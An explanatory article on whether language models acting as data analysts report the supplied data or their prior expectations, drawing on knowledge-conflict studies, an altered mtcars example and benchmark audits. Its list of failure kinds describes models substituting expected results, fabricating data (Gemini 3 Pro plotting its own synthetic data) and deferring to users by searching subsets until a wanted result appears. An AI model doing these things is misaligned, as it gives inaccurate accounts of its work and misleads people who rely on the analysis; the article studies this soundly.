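# Faithfulness to supplied data when language models act as statistical analysts

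## What it means to report a dataset faithfully

People now ask language models to analyze spreadsheets, survey files and experimental results. A model's analysis is faithful if it describes the file it was given rather than what files of that kind usually contain. Because models are trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, they can often predict the usual contents quite well without opening the file. Most datasets look roughly as one would expect, so faithful and unfaithful analyses usually agree, and readers can't easily tell them apart. They differ when the data are unusual, which is when people most need the analysis.

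This use of models is already common. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) maps 45 systems onto six stages of a data project, from acquiring the data to monitoring the finished product. OpenAI's internal data agent serves about 4,000 employees and can search some 70,000 datasets, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*.

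### How a model analyses data

On its own, a model only produces text. To analyse a file, it needs software that runs the code it writes and returns the results. A model that runs code and tools in a loop like this is called an agent, and the software and prompting around it are called the harness.

The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students, describes the usual steps. After the upload, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names and data types. The user asks a question in ordinary language ("What is the average GPA by major?"), the model writes Python code to answer it, and the harness runs the code and returns the output. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* adds that the code runs in a notebook that keeps its variables between steps, and advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. Anthropic's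 model, Claude, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude writes a Python file, runs it in a sealed container with no internet access, and gets back the printed output and any error messages.

Charts need one more step, because the model has to look at the image it has made. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for the public tables of Statistics Netherlands. It has four tools, which it uses to list the files, read the top of a file, run Python and open the resulting image. The agent plans, writes code, runs it and reads the output, repeating this cycle up to a fixed number of times.

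In all of these systems, the model may never have the whole dataset in its context. Suleymanli and colleagues put all the raw data into the prompt in an earlier version that allowed only a single response. The models mixed up data types and subsets, so the team replaced the data with the column names, one sample row and a description. A model therefore typically has only a few rows, some labels, and whatever its code prints or draws, and anything else it writes about the file is a guess. The model also chooses when to run code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude judges whether running code would help, and answers simple arithmetic and factual questions directly.

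The guesses come from parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is everything the model receives when it is used, including instructions, documents, data files, tool outputs and images. An expectation, or prior, is what the model would predict about a dataset before looking at it. Column names strongly influence that expectation. OpenAI recommends descriptive headers in plain language, which is sensible because a model can infer little from a column headed "V7". But a column headed "horsepower" also leads the model to draw on what it has learned about engines. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the parametric knowledge disagree.

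### Three questions an analyst answers

An analyst with a new dataset has to determine what it shows, whether it is trustworthy, and what is true of the world. People tend not to separate these three questions in ordinary speech, and that is usually harmless.

In the strict sense, a report is faithful to a dataset if a reader could recompute every statement about the dataset from the data. Once the analyst has chosen the file and the statistic, the answer is a particular number that anyone would get from that file, whatever they believe, so expectations should not affect the report.

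Calculation alone cannot show whether a dataset is trustworthy. An analyst has to know how long people live to recognize that an age of 190 is a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* gives an example of using such expectations properly. When an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance because a faulty join between two tables has returned zero rows, the agent looks for the cause and tries again. It uses its expectation about the number of rows to find the bug, rather than to make up the missing rows.

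A conclusion about the world should draw on everything the analyst knows, not only the file, so it can differ greatly from what the data alone suggest. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. An honest report had to include those results, but nobody should have concluded from them that the search engine had improved. Presumably, people who could not find what they wanted searched again.

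Richard Royall made a similar division in the philosophy of statistics, asking separately what one should believe, how one should act, and what the data are evidence for. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post critical of Royall, sets out the three questions. The question of what a dataset shows is narrower than any of them, because a correlation computed from a file is not yet evidence for anything outside it.

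A model must be able to use its prior knowledge to judge a dataset without letting that knowledge alter its description of the data. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, considered telling models to forget what they know and just describe the plot. They rejected this as a general solution because a useful analyst must also be able to doubt a plot based on outside knowledge.

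### A worked example

The mtcars dataset, which comes with the statistical language R, describes 32 car models from the 1970s. Its horsepower and fuel economy (miles per gallon) columns have a correlation of about −0.78, so more powerful cars tend to go less far on a gallon. Suppose a line of code replaces each car's horsepower with the maximum horsepower minus that car's horsepower. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) used this alteration to test language models on plots. The altered file is a counterfactual dataset, one that contradicts what a language model is likely to expect.

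The new correlation is exactly the old one with its sign changed. Correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Subtracting a variable from a constant reverses the sign of its covariance with anything else and leaves its standard deviation alone, so

r(max − x, y) = −r(x, y) = +0.78.

An analyst who receives only the altered file and computes the correlation will get +0.78. That is what this dataset shows.

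Should the analyst trust it? Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after one has seen its effect, turns the suspicion into a figure. Take some purely illustrative numbers. Suppose that 2% of such files contain a coding error in one of these columns, that such an error reverses the sign of the correlation 25% of the time, and that in sound data on cars the sign comes out reversed only 0.1% of the time. Then

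P(error | reversed sign) = (0.02 × 0.25) / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.00500 / 0.00598 ≈ 0.84.

Errors are rare, but real reversals are rarer, so once a reversal appears, an error is about 84% likely. Checking the data further would raise that probability, because the most powerful car in the original data is now listed with zero horsepower, which no working car has.

The report should give the correlation as +0.78, say that this is the opposite of the usual relationship, and warn that the horsepower column probably contains an error, which the user should check. This warning is a flag, meaning a statement that the data look wrong or surprising. A flag is added to the faithful report and never replaces it. The analyst can still believe that powerful cars use more fuel, since one probably faulty file of 32 cars is weak evidence against it.

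Reporting −0.78 is wrong however strongly the analyst expects it, because it is a false statement about the file even if the chance of an error is 99.9%. It may not be the corrected value either. Nobody knows what the repaired column contains until somebody finds the error, and repairing shuffled rows or a bad merge would give a different number from undoing a clean reversal. In the remaining 16% of cases, the data are sound and the reversal is a discovery. A user who sees the expected −0.78 also has no reason to look at the column again, so the error passes into the next analysis. An analyst who does find the faulty line of code can undo it and report −0.78 as a corrected figure beside the original +0.78, describing the correction so that anyone can recompute both.

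The 84% probability of an error is much less certain than the +0.78 correlation, because it depends on how often sound data would reverse the sign. If that happened 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, perhaps because the file covered an unusual class of vehicle, the probability would fall to 34%. Reasonable analysts could disagree about how prominently to flag the result, even though they would agree on the correlation.

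### Why the analyst's beliefs should stay out of the figure

Bayesian statistics offers a reasonable objection to faithful reporting. It recommends combining data with prior knowledge, which usually gives a better estimate of the truth than the data alone. On this view, a model with extensive prior knowledge of cars should report its best estimate.

The economists Andrews and Shapiro (2022), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, seem to give the clearest answer to what faithful reporting means. They compare two ways of judging a report. In the decision model, the reader adopts the reported number, and a good report is one close to the truth. In the communication model, readers have different priors, and each updates on the report and then makes their own best decision. The two models can rank the same reports in opposite orders.

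Their main example is a trial of deworming drugs. Suppose everyone agrees that the drugs cannot reduce children's weight gain. The estimated effect may still be negative, because sampling error can make the treated children gain less than the untreated ones. In the decision model, the analyst should report zero, which is certain to be nearer the truth than any negative number. In the communication model, the analyst should report the negative estimate, because a more negative estimate is weaker evidence for a large benefit, and rounding up to zero discards that information. Readers lose nothing by seeing the negative number, since they can rule out a harmful effect for themselves. Practice follows the communication model. In a 1996 trial by Kruger and colleagues, 15 treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and 14 untreated ones gained 1.0 kg, and the researchers published those figures although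 they expected a benefit. Four of the 22 estimates in a later review were negative, and none of the studies behind them had censored its estimate at zero.

Andrews and Shapiro prove a general version. If one report is a coarsened or scrambled version of another, no reader can expect to do better with it than with the original, whatever their prior. If the analyst can report sufficient statistics (summaries that retain everything the data hold about the unknown quantities), no other report does better for any reader. The result applies even to methods that improve estimates. With three or more trial sites, the James–Stein estimator, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero, has a lower total expected squared error than the raw differences. Readers who do their own updating are still better off with the raw differences. Substitution is the limiting case. If a model would write "−0.78" for any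 file with columns for horsepower and fuel economy, its report holds no information about the file.

Mixing also makes readers count a prior twice. Courts have a rule against this. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. According to *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024), the expert's job is to supply the likelihood ratio, and the prior odds belong to the court. If the court already favours a hypothesis at 4 to 1 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the court should end at 40 to 1. But if the expert shares the court's prior, multiplies it in and presents 40 as the strength of the evidence, the court will multiply again and reach 160 to 1. Something similar happens when a user who already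 believes that powerful cars burn more fuel receives −0.78 from a model with the same belief. The user takes the figure as new confirmation, although it comes from the same textbook knowledge as the user's own belief.

In Andrews and Shapiro's model, the analyst announces the reporting rule in advance, so readers know when a zero may stand for a negative number. Such a user gets no warning that a language model will sometimes substitute one value for another.

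The argument has limits. An analyst who has only one reader, and knows that reader's prior, may as well report the reader's best decision. The decision model also fits better where one committee decides for everybody. Under certain conditions, the models stop conflicting if the analyst only wants to minimise the worst expected loss among the readers. These exceptions are of little use to a general-purpose language model, because its readers' priors are unknown and those readers will often pass the figures on.

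The same reasoning supports abstention, which means declining to give a result or asking for clarification when the data do not support a result. In another of Andrews and Shapiro's examples, several treatments tie in a trial. If the analyst picks one at random, doctors who had their own reasons to prefer another will not learn of the tie, so reporting that the trial was inconclusive serves them better.

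### Twyman's law and the case for flagging

The argument so far supports reporting the number unchanged. The case for adding a flag rests on a rule of thumb from the media researcher Tony Twyman, which *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives as "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The paper discusses A/B tests, experiments that show each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random. One published test claimed that a new page had raised the rate of conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted) by 337%. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one 12 from 75, with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain anywhere near that size.

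They put the doubt through Bayes' rule, much as in the car example. The probability that a statistically significant gain is false is

απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)),

where π is the prior probability that the change does nothing, α is the chance of a significant gain when it does nothing (here 0.025), and 1 − β is the chance of detecting a real effect. With so few visitors that last chance was about 3%. Even if a third of all ideas work, the highest success rate in their table, the result had a 63% chance of being false.

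The records in that case may have been sound; the sample was too small. In other cases the striking figure is a data artifact, a pattern produced by errors in recording, merging or processing. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) retells an example from the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia. A test of rounded corners on a donation box gave an estimated effect of −15%. The staff found this implausibly large and called in a statistician, who noticed that the treatment group's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, had varied between 50% and 100%. The assignment or the recording had a bug. If somebody had quietly replaced −15% with a more believable number, the staff would have had no reason to call in the statistician.

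The same paper discusses a published claim that rounded corners raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Three replications, each with about two million users or more, gave 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. Expectations based on earlier tests were a good guide here, and they prompted a better experiment. The 55% is still the correct figure for the original 919 visits.

### The kinds of failure

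An analyst can go wrong with the altered car file in several ways, and language models are capable of all of them.

- Substitution is reporting the expected result as if it had been there in the data. The model writes that fuel economy falls as horsepower rises, with or without a "−0.78" attached.
- Fabrication is creating data or results that nobody supplied or computed. The file fails to open, and the model types in 32 plausible cars and analyses those. It may or may not disclose this. Altman and Couch found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, often plotted synthetic data of its own making in place of the data they had provided.
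- In a contradicted explanation, the model's code prints +0.78 and the paragraph underneath explains why powerful engines burn more fuel. The number is right, and the explanation belongs to some other dataset.
- Deference to the user begins with the request. Someone asks for confirmation that powerful cars are thirsty, and the model confirms it, or tries subsets and methods until one of them yields a negative coefficient.
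- Uncritical acceptance is the opposite error. The model reports +0.78 correctly and goes on to praise the efficiency of large engines, with no mention of the car that has zero horsepower. A reader could recompute every figure in such a report and would still come away with a broken column and a false belief about cars.

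## How models weigh memory against supplied text

Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use question answering over text. A researcher asks a model a factual question, supplies a passage that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give, and records which answer it gives. Few of these experiments involve calculation, so they only loosely resemble data analysis. But they isolate the choice between an expectation and supplied evidence that contradicts it, which also arises whenever data are surprising.

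### The standard experiment

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, set up the experiment in five steps, which later studies adapted.

1. The researchers ask the question closed-book, meaning without any passage. If the question is who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, a model might answer "Demis Hassabis" and add some background about him.
2. They swap in another answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
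3. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks that each passage really supports its answer.
4. The researchers show the model its own background text and repeat the question. If the answer changes, they drop the question, because the model's memory of the fact was not firm.
5. They supply the contradicting passage, alone or alongside others, and the model picks the memory answer, the contradicting answer or "uncertain".

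They summarize the outcome as a memorization ratio,

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c),

where f_m is the number of memory answers and f_c the number of contradicting ones. If a model gives 30 memory answers, 60 contradicting answers and 10 "uncertain" ones, M is 30/90, or 33%. The ratio leaves out the uncertain answers, which is a pity from an analyst's point of view, since abstention is sometimes the right response.

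Results on whether models favor supplied text over memory mean little without a closed-book step, which tests what the model can answer without that text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that small open models almost never gave a book's actual author when the prompt named a different one. The smaller models could not name the actual author even when the prompt did not contradict it, so they had no memory to override.

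### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) made passages that contradicted what models had memorized by replacing the answer in a real passage with another name of the same type. In one example, the figure at the gates of heaven became Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, but the passage still described the figure as keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". Models often still answered from memory, for up to 20% of the questions in one dataset and up to 75% in another, according to *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024).

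Xie and colleagues reproduced this pattern and showed that it depended on how the false passages were written. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer in the rest of the passage. One of their edited passages calls London the capital of the USA but mentions the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch lacked these clues. One says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a government website and a royal palace in support. When all the evidence was of this kind, ChatGPT gave the answer from memory in only 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9% (both March 2023 versions).

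When the models saw one passage supporting their memory and one contradicting it, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose to 43% and GPT-4's to 65%. When two passages contradicted memory and one supported it, GPT-4 still gave the memory answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. That seems fair for GPT-4, but ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the contradicting passage, since a model with no preference would score 50%. The test also has a confound, because each model had written its own supporting passage and may have favoured the familiar wording. The order of the passages also affected the results, regardless of what the model knew. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, had a ratio of 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

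*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's top ten results give conflicting answers to about a quarter of unambiguous factual questions.

Kortukov and colleagues objected that both designs are artificial, since people normally supply documents to correct a model, not mislead it. From six question-answering datasets, they selected the questions that a model got wrong without a document, then supplied the real document containing the right answer. Llama 2 7B and two Mistral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. But Llama 2 gave the correct answer only 77% of the time on average, and in most of the remaining cases it switched to a different wrong answer.

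In the few cases where a model kept its remembered answer despite the document, that wrong answer often appeared somewhere in the text. For example, one model guessed that Beyoncé was the headline act at the 2016 Super Bowl, and it kept that answer after reading a report that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. To test this effect directly, the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the rate at which Llama 2 kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12%.

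These results are compatible. Models mostly follow a coherent passage when nothing else in the prompt supports what they remember, but they rely on memory much more often when the passage retains traces of the original fact or the remembered answer also appears in the context. The low rates with real documents probably also reflect a selection effect. A model's memory is presumably weakest on the questions it gets wrong, whereas Longpre and colleagues contradicted facts that models had right.

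### Altering numbers by degrees

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) come closer to data analysis in *ClashEval*, because they changed numbers by controlled amounts. They collected 1,294 questions in six domains, each with a document containing the answer. For drug doses, sports records and news figures, they multiplied the true value by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". Six models then answered each question with and without the document.

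One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the document gave the dose as 30 or 45 mg, GPT-4o reported that number. When the document gave it as 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg.

As in that example, the model adopted the document's value less often the further it lay from the model's closed-book answer. The model also adopted it less often when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) of that answer. The slope of adoption rate against confidence ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across domains and models. At −0.45, a model that was 90% confident would adopt the document's value 18 percentage points less often than one that was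 50% confident.

Both relations are sensible when the question is about the world, since a dose ten times the usual one is more likely to be a misprint than a dose that is slightly off, but they are faults when the question is about what the document says. If models treat datasets in the same way, they will report slightly unexpected values correctly and replace very unexpected ones with the value they expected. A model that does this would hide a tenfold error in a column, which is the kind of error a user most needs to hear about.

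The table gives the share of answers that matched the model's prior (its closed-book answer), the document, or neither. The left half covers questions where only the prior was right, and the right half covers those where only the document was right.

| Model (2024) | Prior right: gave prior | Prior right: gave document's value | Prior right: neither | Document right: gave prior | Document right: gave document's value | Document right: neither |
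|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% | 5% | 88% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 4% | 79% | 17% |

GPT-4o repeated the document's false value 61% of the time, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure because it could have corrected the value. They rate Claude Opus, which substituted its own value 59% of the time, as the best model. An analyst who wanted to know what the document said would rank GPT-4o above Claude Opus. Neither ranking is quite fair, because the models were told in the standard prompt to use the retrieved context to answer a factual question, but not what to do if the context looked wrong. The best response would have been to give the document's value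 and add that it was implausible, but the scoring has no category for that.

The low rate in the right half of the table, 4%, is not a good estimate of how often models ignore surprising data. Those documents were unaltered, so their values were realistic. The models had also got these questions wrong, so they were presumably less confident about them.

Both the wording of the prompt and the amount of supplied text affected how often models followed that text. GPT-4 followed the document more often when a strict prompt told it to rely only on the supplied context than when a loose one invited it to use its judgment. With four related documents added, GPT-4o repeated a false value in 38% of cases, down from 58%. Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that compares the probabilities the model assigns to its answers with and without the document, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. This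 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but roughly quadrupled the rate at which it kept a wrong answer from memory. A user who wants better facts might accept that tradeoff, but in data analysis the correction would automatically replace some supplied values with remembered ones.

### Results from newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) repeated the basic test in May 2026 with newer models and 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects. Each question came with a single sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A second version used the same questions and false sentences, but the model's own closed-book answer was already in the conversation when the false sentence appeared. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%.

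In that second version, models followed the context less often when the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, followed the context for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones. ClashEval had found much the same relation between confidence and adoption two years earlier, using a different measure. However, the newer study changed names, not magnitudes, so it does not update ClashEval's finding that models reject more extreme numbers more often.

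Researchers disagree about which remembered facts supplied text is least likely to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that the best predictor is how changeable or disputed a fact is, ahead of how popular it is, and that models were harder to persuade about changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found that it predicted nothing once popularity was taken into account. This is probably because the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, where edits reflect editors' activity more than changes in the world. The disagreement matters for data analysis because people mostly analyze things that change, such as prices, sales and infection rates, and if the keynote is right, models may resist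 new figures on these subjects.

### Tasks that need knowledge and tasks that do not

In all of these studies the task stayed roughly the same while the evidence varied. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task. They first identified what each model consistently maintained on a question, for instance that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, came from boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact. They then prepared a passage that agreed, one that contradicted it plausibly (the pull of Mars's gravity made the grooves) and one that contradicted it absurdly (a dance party made them). Each passage served in several tasks:

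- copying out the sentence that answers the question, which needs no knowledge;
- answering from the passage alone, with some paraphrase or inference;
- answering from memory alone and ignoring the passage;
- setting out both the passage's answer and the remembered one.

A further task supplied two passages that contradicted each other and asked for an answer based on both.

Conflict hardly affected the copying task, and some models did slightly better with the absurd passage. It lowered all six models' scores on every other kind of task. When told to answer only from the passage, the most recent model, GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version), scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. When told to answer only from memory, it scored 89% with an agreeing passage, 34% with a plausible contradiction and 72% with an absurd one. In both cases, the source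 the model was supposed to ignore affected its answers. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not the ordering.

This seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's result that newer models almost perfectly follow an instruction to use only the supplied text. The tasks may explain the difference. Jeripity Venkata asked models to repeat a name from a single sentence, which is close to copying, whereas Sun and colleagues asked them to work out an answer from a longer passage and explain it before choosing.

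For data analysis, this predicts that models will handle calculation better than interpretation. Interpreting a mean takes a great deal of subject knowledge, while computing it takes almost none, particularly when code does the arithmetic and the model only has to copy the output. In the altered car file example, a model whose code prints +0.78 has little reason to write anything else in the results table. If the user then asks why fuel economy rises with horsepower in this file, the model has to draw on what it learned about engines in training, nearly all of which explains why fuel economy falls as horsepower rises.

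An analyst also needs knowledge before calculating anything, so the division isn't clean. The analyst has to decide which column holds the outcome, whether a zero means "none" or "not recorded", and which rows to exclude as outliers. An expectation can influence any of these decisions, even if the arithmetic that follows is flawless.

Sun and colleagues also found that conflict affects models used as graders. They gave GPT-4o a reference answer and asked whether another model's output agreed with it. One output matched the reference answer by saying that people can treat toothache at home, but it also recommended motor oil, which came from the deliberately absurd passage. GPT-4o marked the output incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the human graders agreed with each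 other at 0.90. A model that grades data reports might similarly penalize a faithful account of strange data. Recomputing the figures avoids that problem.

### Inside the network

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the next word will go. Researchers can study a head by setting its output to zero and measuring how the probabilities of the remembered and supplied answers change. Jin and colleagues (2024) used such methods to identify "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the supplied one. If heads had fixed roles, a simple remedy for substitution would be to turn off the memory heads whenever a model has to report a document or dataset.

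Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the same attention head can push a model toward its memory in one case and toward the supplied text in another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and questions about capital cities. They contradicted the model's memory with either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. Of the four heads with the largest effect when the model was given a sentence, two had the opposite effect when it was given a paragraph. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the supplied answer by 0.13 in the sentence case and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph case.

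Interventions that worked individually also interfered with each other. Li and colleagues tried to make the model give the remembered answer despite a false paragraph. The probability of that answer was 0.03 without intervention. It rose to 0.12 when they intervened on the single most effective head and 0.24 with the top three, but was only 0.14 with the top ten. This is probably because changing earlier heads alters the input to later ones, and so changes what they do.

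A simplified mathematical model suggests how one head can come to do both jobs. Li and colleagues consider a two-layer network that learns two tasks. In factual recall, it learns to produce the stored answer for a subject, such as Beijing for the capital of China. In induction, it learns to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. They show that ordinary training can build both abilities into the same second-layer head. When a prompt triggers both, the network gives the remembered answer if

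exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄,

and otherwise gives the answer from the context. Here C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the head attends to the word in the context and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it then promotes the copied answer and the remembered one. Attention enters through an exponential, so a modest change in C₁ or C₂ can reverse the outcome. Real models are far more complicated, but the result makes the role-switching less mysterious.

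Li and colleagues designed an intervention that takes this into account. They use a few examples to find heads that push the answer the same way in every type of conflict. The model then runs twice. The first run records those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them at the same places, so that the corrections do not depend on activations that other corrections have already changed. When given false paragraphs, Gemma answered from memory 0.2% of the time without the intervention and 73% with it, averaged over six kinds of fact. Jin and colleagues' method of removing heads reached 42%.

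Faithful reporting requires the opposite adjustment, towards the context, which produced smaller gains. Averaged over five datasets, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 45% to 66% for Gemma and from 43% to 67% for Llama 3 8B. Instructing the models to use the context raised the share by only two to four percentage points. On questions with swapped names in the style of Longpre and colleagues, Llama 3 gave the supplied answer only 35% of the time, up from 19%. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which people who use Claude or ChatGPT through a website don't have. Developers of such systems can also train a model to follow its context.

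In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on short prompts that first assert a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital in question-and-answer form. They converted each layer's internal state into word probabilities to see which answer it favored, but did not intervene on attention heads. The supplied and remembered answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Larger models tended to rely on memory more. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, while the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 relied on memory 21 points more.

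The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used the question-and-answer form above, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A plausible reason is that "of course" suggests that common knowledge should follow. Both prompts contained the false statement, so a test using only one wording would have found the model either entirely faithful to its context or almost entirely unfaithful. These were raw text completions of at most ten tokens, without the usual chat format, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use, but a single rate of "reliance on memory" for a model probably still means little without the prompt that produced it.

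### From one sentence to a table of rows

In nearly all of these experiments, the supplied text states the answer it supports, whereas a dataset usually doesn't. In the altered car file, for example, the correlation of +0.78 has to be computed from the rows. A model that runs the code and reads the output is in much the same position as Jeripity Venkata's models, which were given a single plain sentence, and it will probably report what it reads. A model that does not run the code has only the column names and perhaps a sample row, which suggest the usual relationship. Models in the text experiments did not have to decide whether to compute anything, so those experiments cannot show how often a model skips that step.

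Rows also differ from passages in how they contradict an expectation. A single passage naming London as the capital of Poland is a contradiction, but a single row showing a powerful car with good fuel economy is only unusual, and the conflict appears only across all 32 rows. A model could therefore read every row correctly and still write the expected summary. With text, a larger volume of evidence helps. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study in which models given 50 to 100 passages gave remembered answers less than 3.6% of the time. But those passages contained answers, and adding a thousand rows need not have the same effect.

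An altered dataset also tends to resemble Longpre and colleagues' edited passages more than Xie and colleagues' coherent ones. Reversing the horsepower column leaves the cars' names, weights and cylinder counts unchanged, and these still fit the original ranking. A data dictionary or a user's question may also state the expected relationship, much as the "Unrelated text" line put the wrong answer back into Kortukov and colleagues' prompts. The evidence from text suggests that memory has the most influence under these conditions.

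Expectations about data are also vaguer than remembered facts. A model either has "Warsaw" stored as the capital of Poland or it doesn't, and the probability it gives that answer is a reasonable measure of its confidence. Its expectation about the correlation between horsepower and fuel economy is more like "negative and fairly strong", which covers −0.70 as well as −0.78. A model can therefore report the direction it expects instead of the one in the supplied data, without reproducing any particular number from memory. Researchers who check only for the original figure would miss this.

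Models can give wrong answers about unfamiliar data without substituting their expectations for it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and quantities in 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects with invented ones, keeping the reasoning that each question required the same. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details. On questions that needed arithmetic, six of the nine had statistically significant drops of about 5 to 7 points. The drops were larger, often around 10 points, on questions that needed other kinds of inference, which fits the pattern in *Task Matters*. Yet when the models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real one. Unfamiliar content apparently made them worse at reasoning without making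 them recite what they remembered. An experiment can therefore show that a model has substituted its expectation only if the wrong result matches what the model would have predicted before seeing the data.

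## Answering data questions without using the data

A wrong answer can show that a model reported what it expected instead of using the data, but a right answer usually doesn't show whether the model opened the file. The simplest way to find out how often models answer correctly without the data is to ask the same questions without supplying the file.

### The DSGym audit

In January 2026, Nie, Wang and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, which are sets of questions with data files and reference answers, in their paper on *DSGym*, software for evaluating and training data-analysis agents. QRData covers statistical and causal reasoning about tables and includes many multiple-choice questions, such as which of two variables causes the other. DiscoveryBench has research-style questions, some based on published studies and some on synthetic data. DAEval consists of short calculations. In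 one, the model has to delete the rows for passengers without a recorded cabin, fill in the missing ages with the median, and report the number of rows left (204) and the median age (36.0).

Without the files, accuracy fell by only 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, compared with 86.8% on DAEval. These are presumably relative drops. If so, a model that scored 60% on QRData with the files would still score about 36% without them, while one that scored 90% on DAEval would fall to about 12%. The form of the answers probably explains much of the difference. A model can easily pick the right option out of three by luck or common sense, but it would rarely guess exact values such as 204 and 36.0.

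A small drop means that the score is a poor measure of analysis. Suppose a model scores s with the files and b without them, and that it keeps its correct blind answers once it has the files. Then it solves

(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the questions that it could not already answer. For s = 0.60 and b = 0.36, that is 37.5%. A model with a lower score of 0.55, but only 0.10 without the files, solves 50% of such questions and is the better analyst. Blind accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores a file when it has one, since it may compute an answer that it could also have guessed. But the benchmark score can't separate these cases, and only the model that computes would notice if the file said something else.

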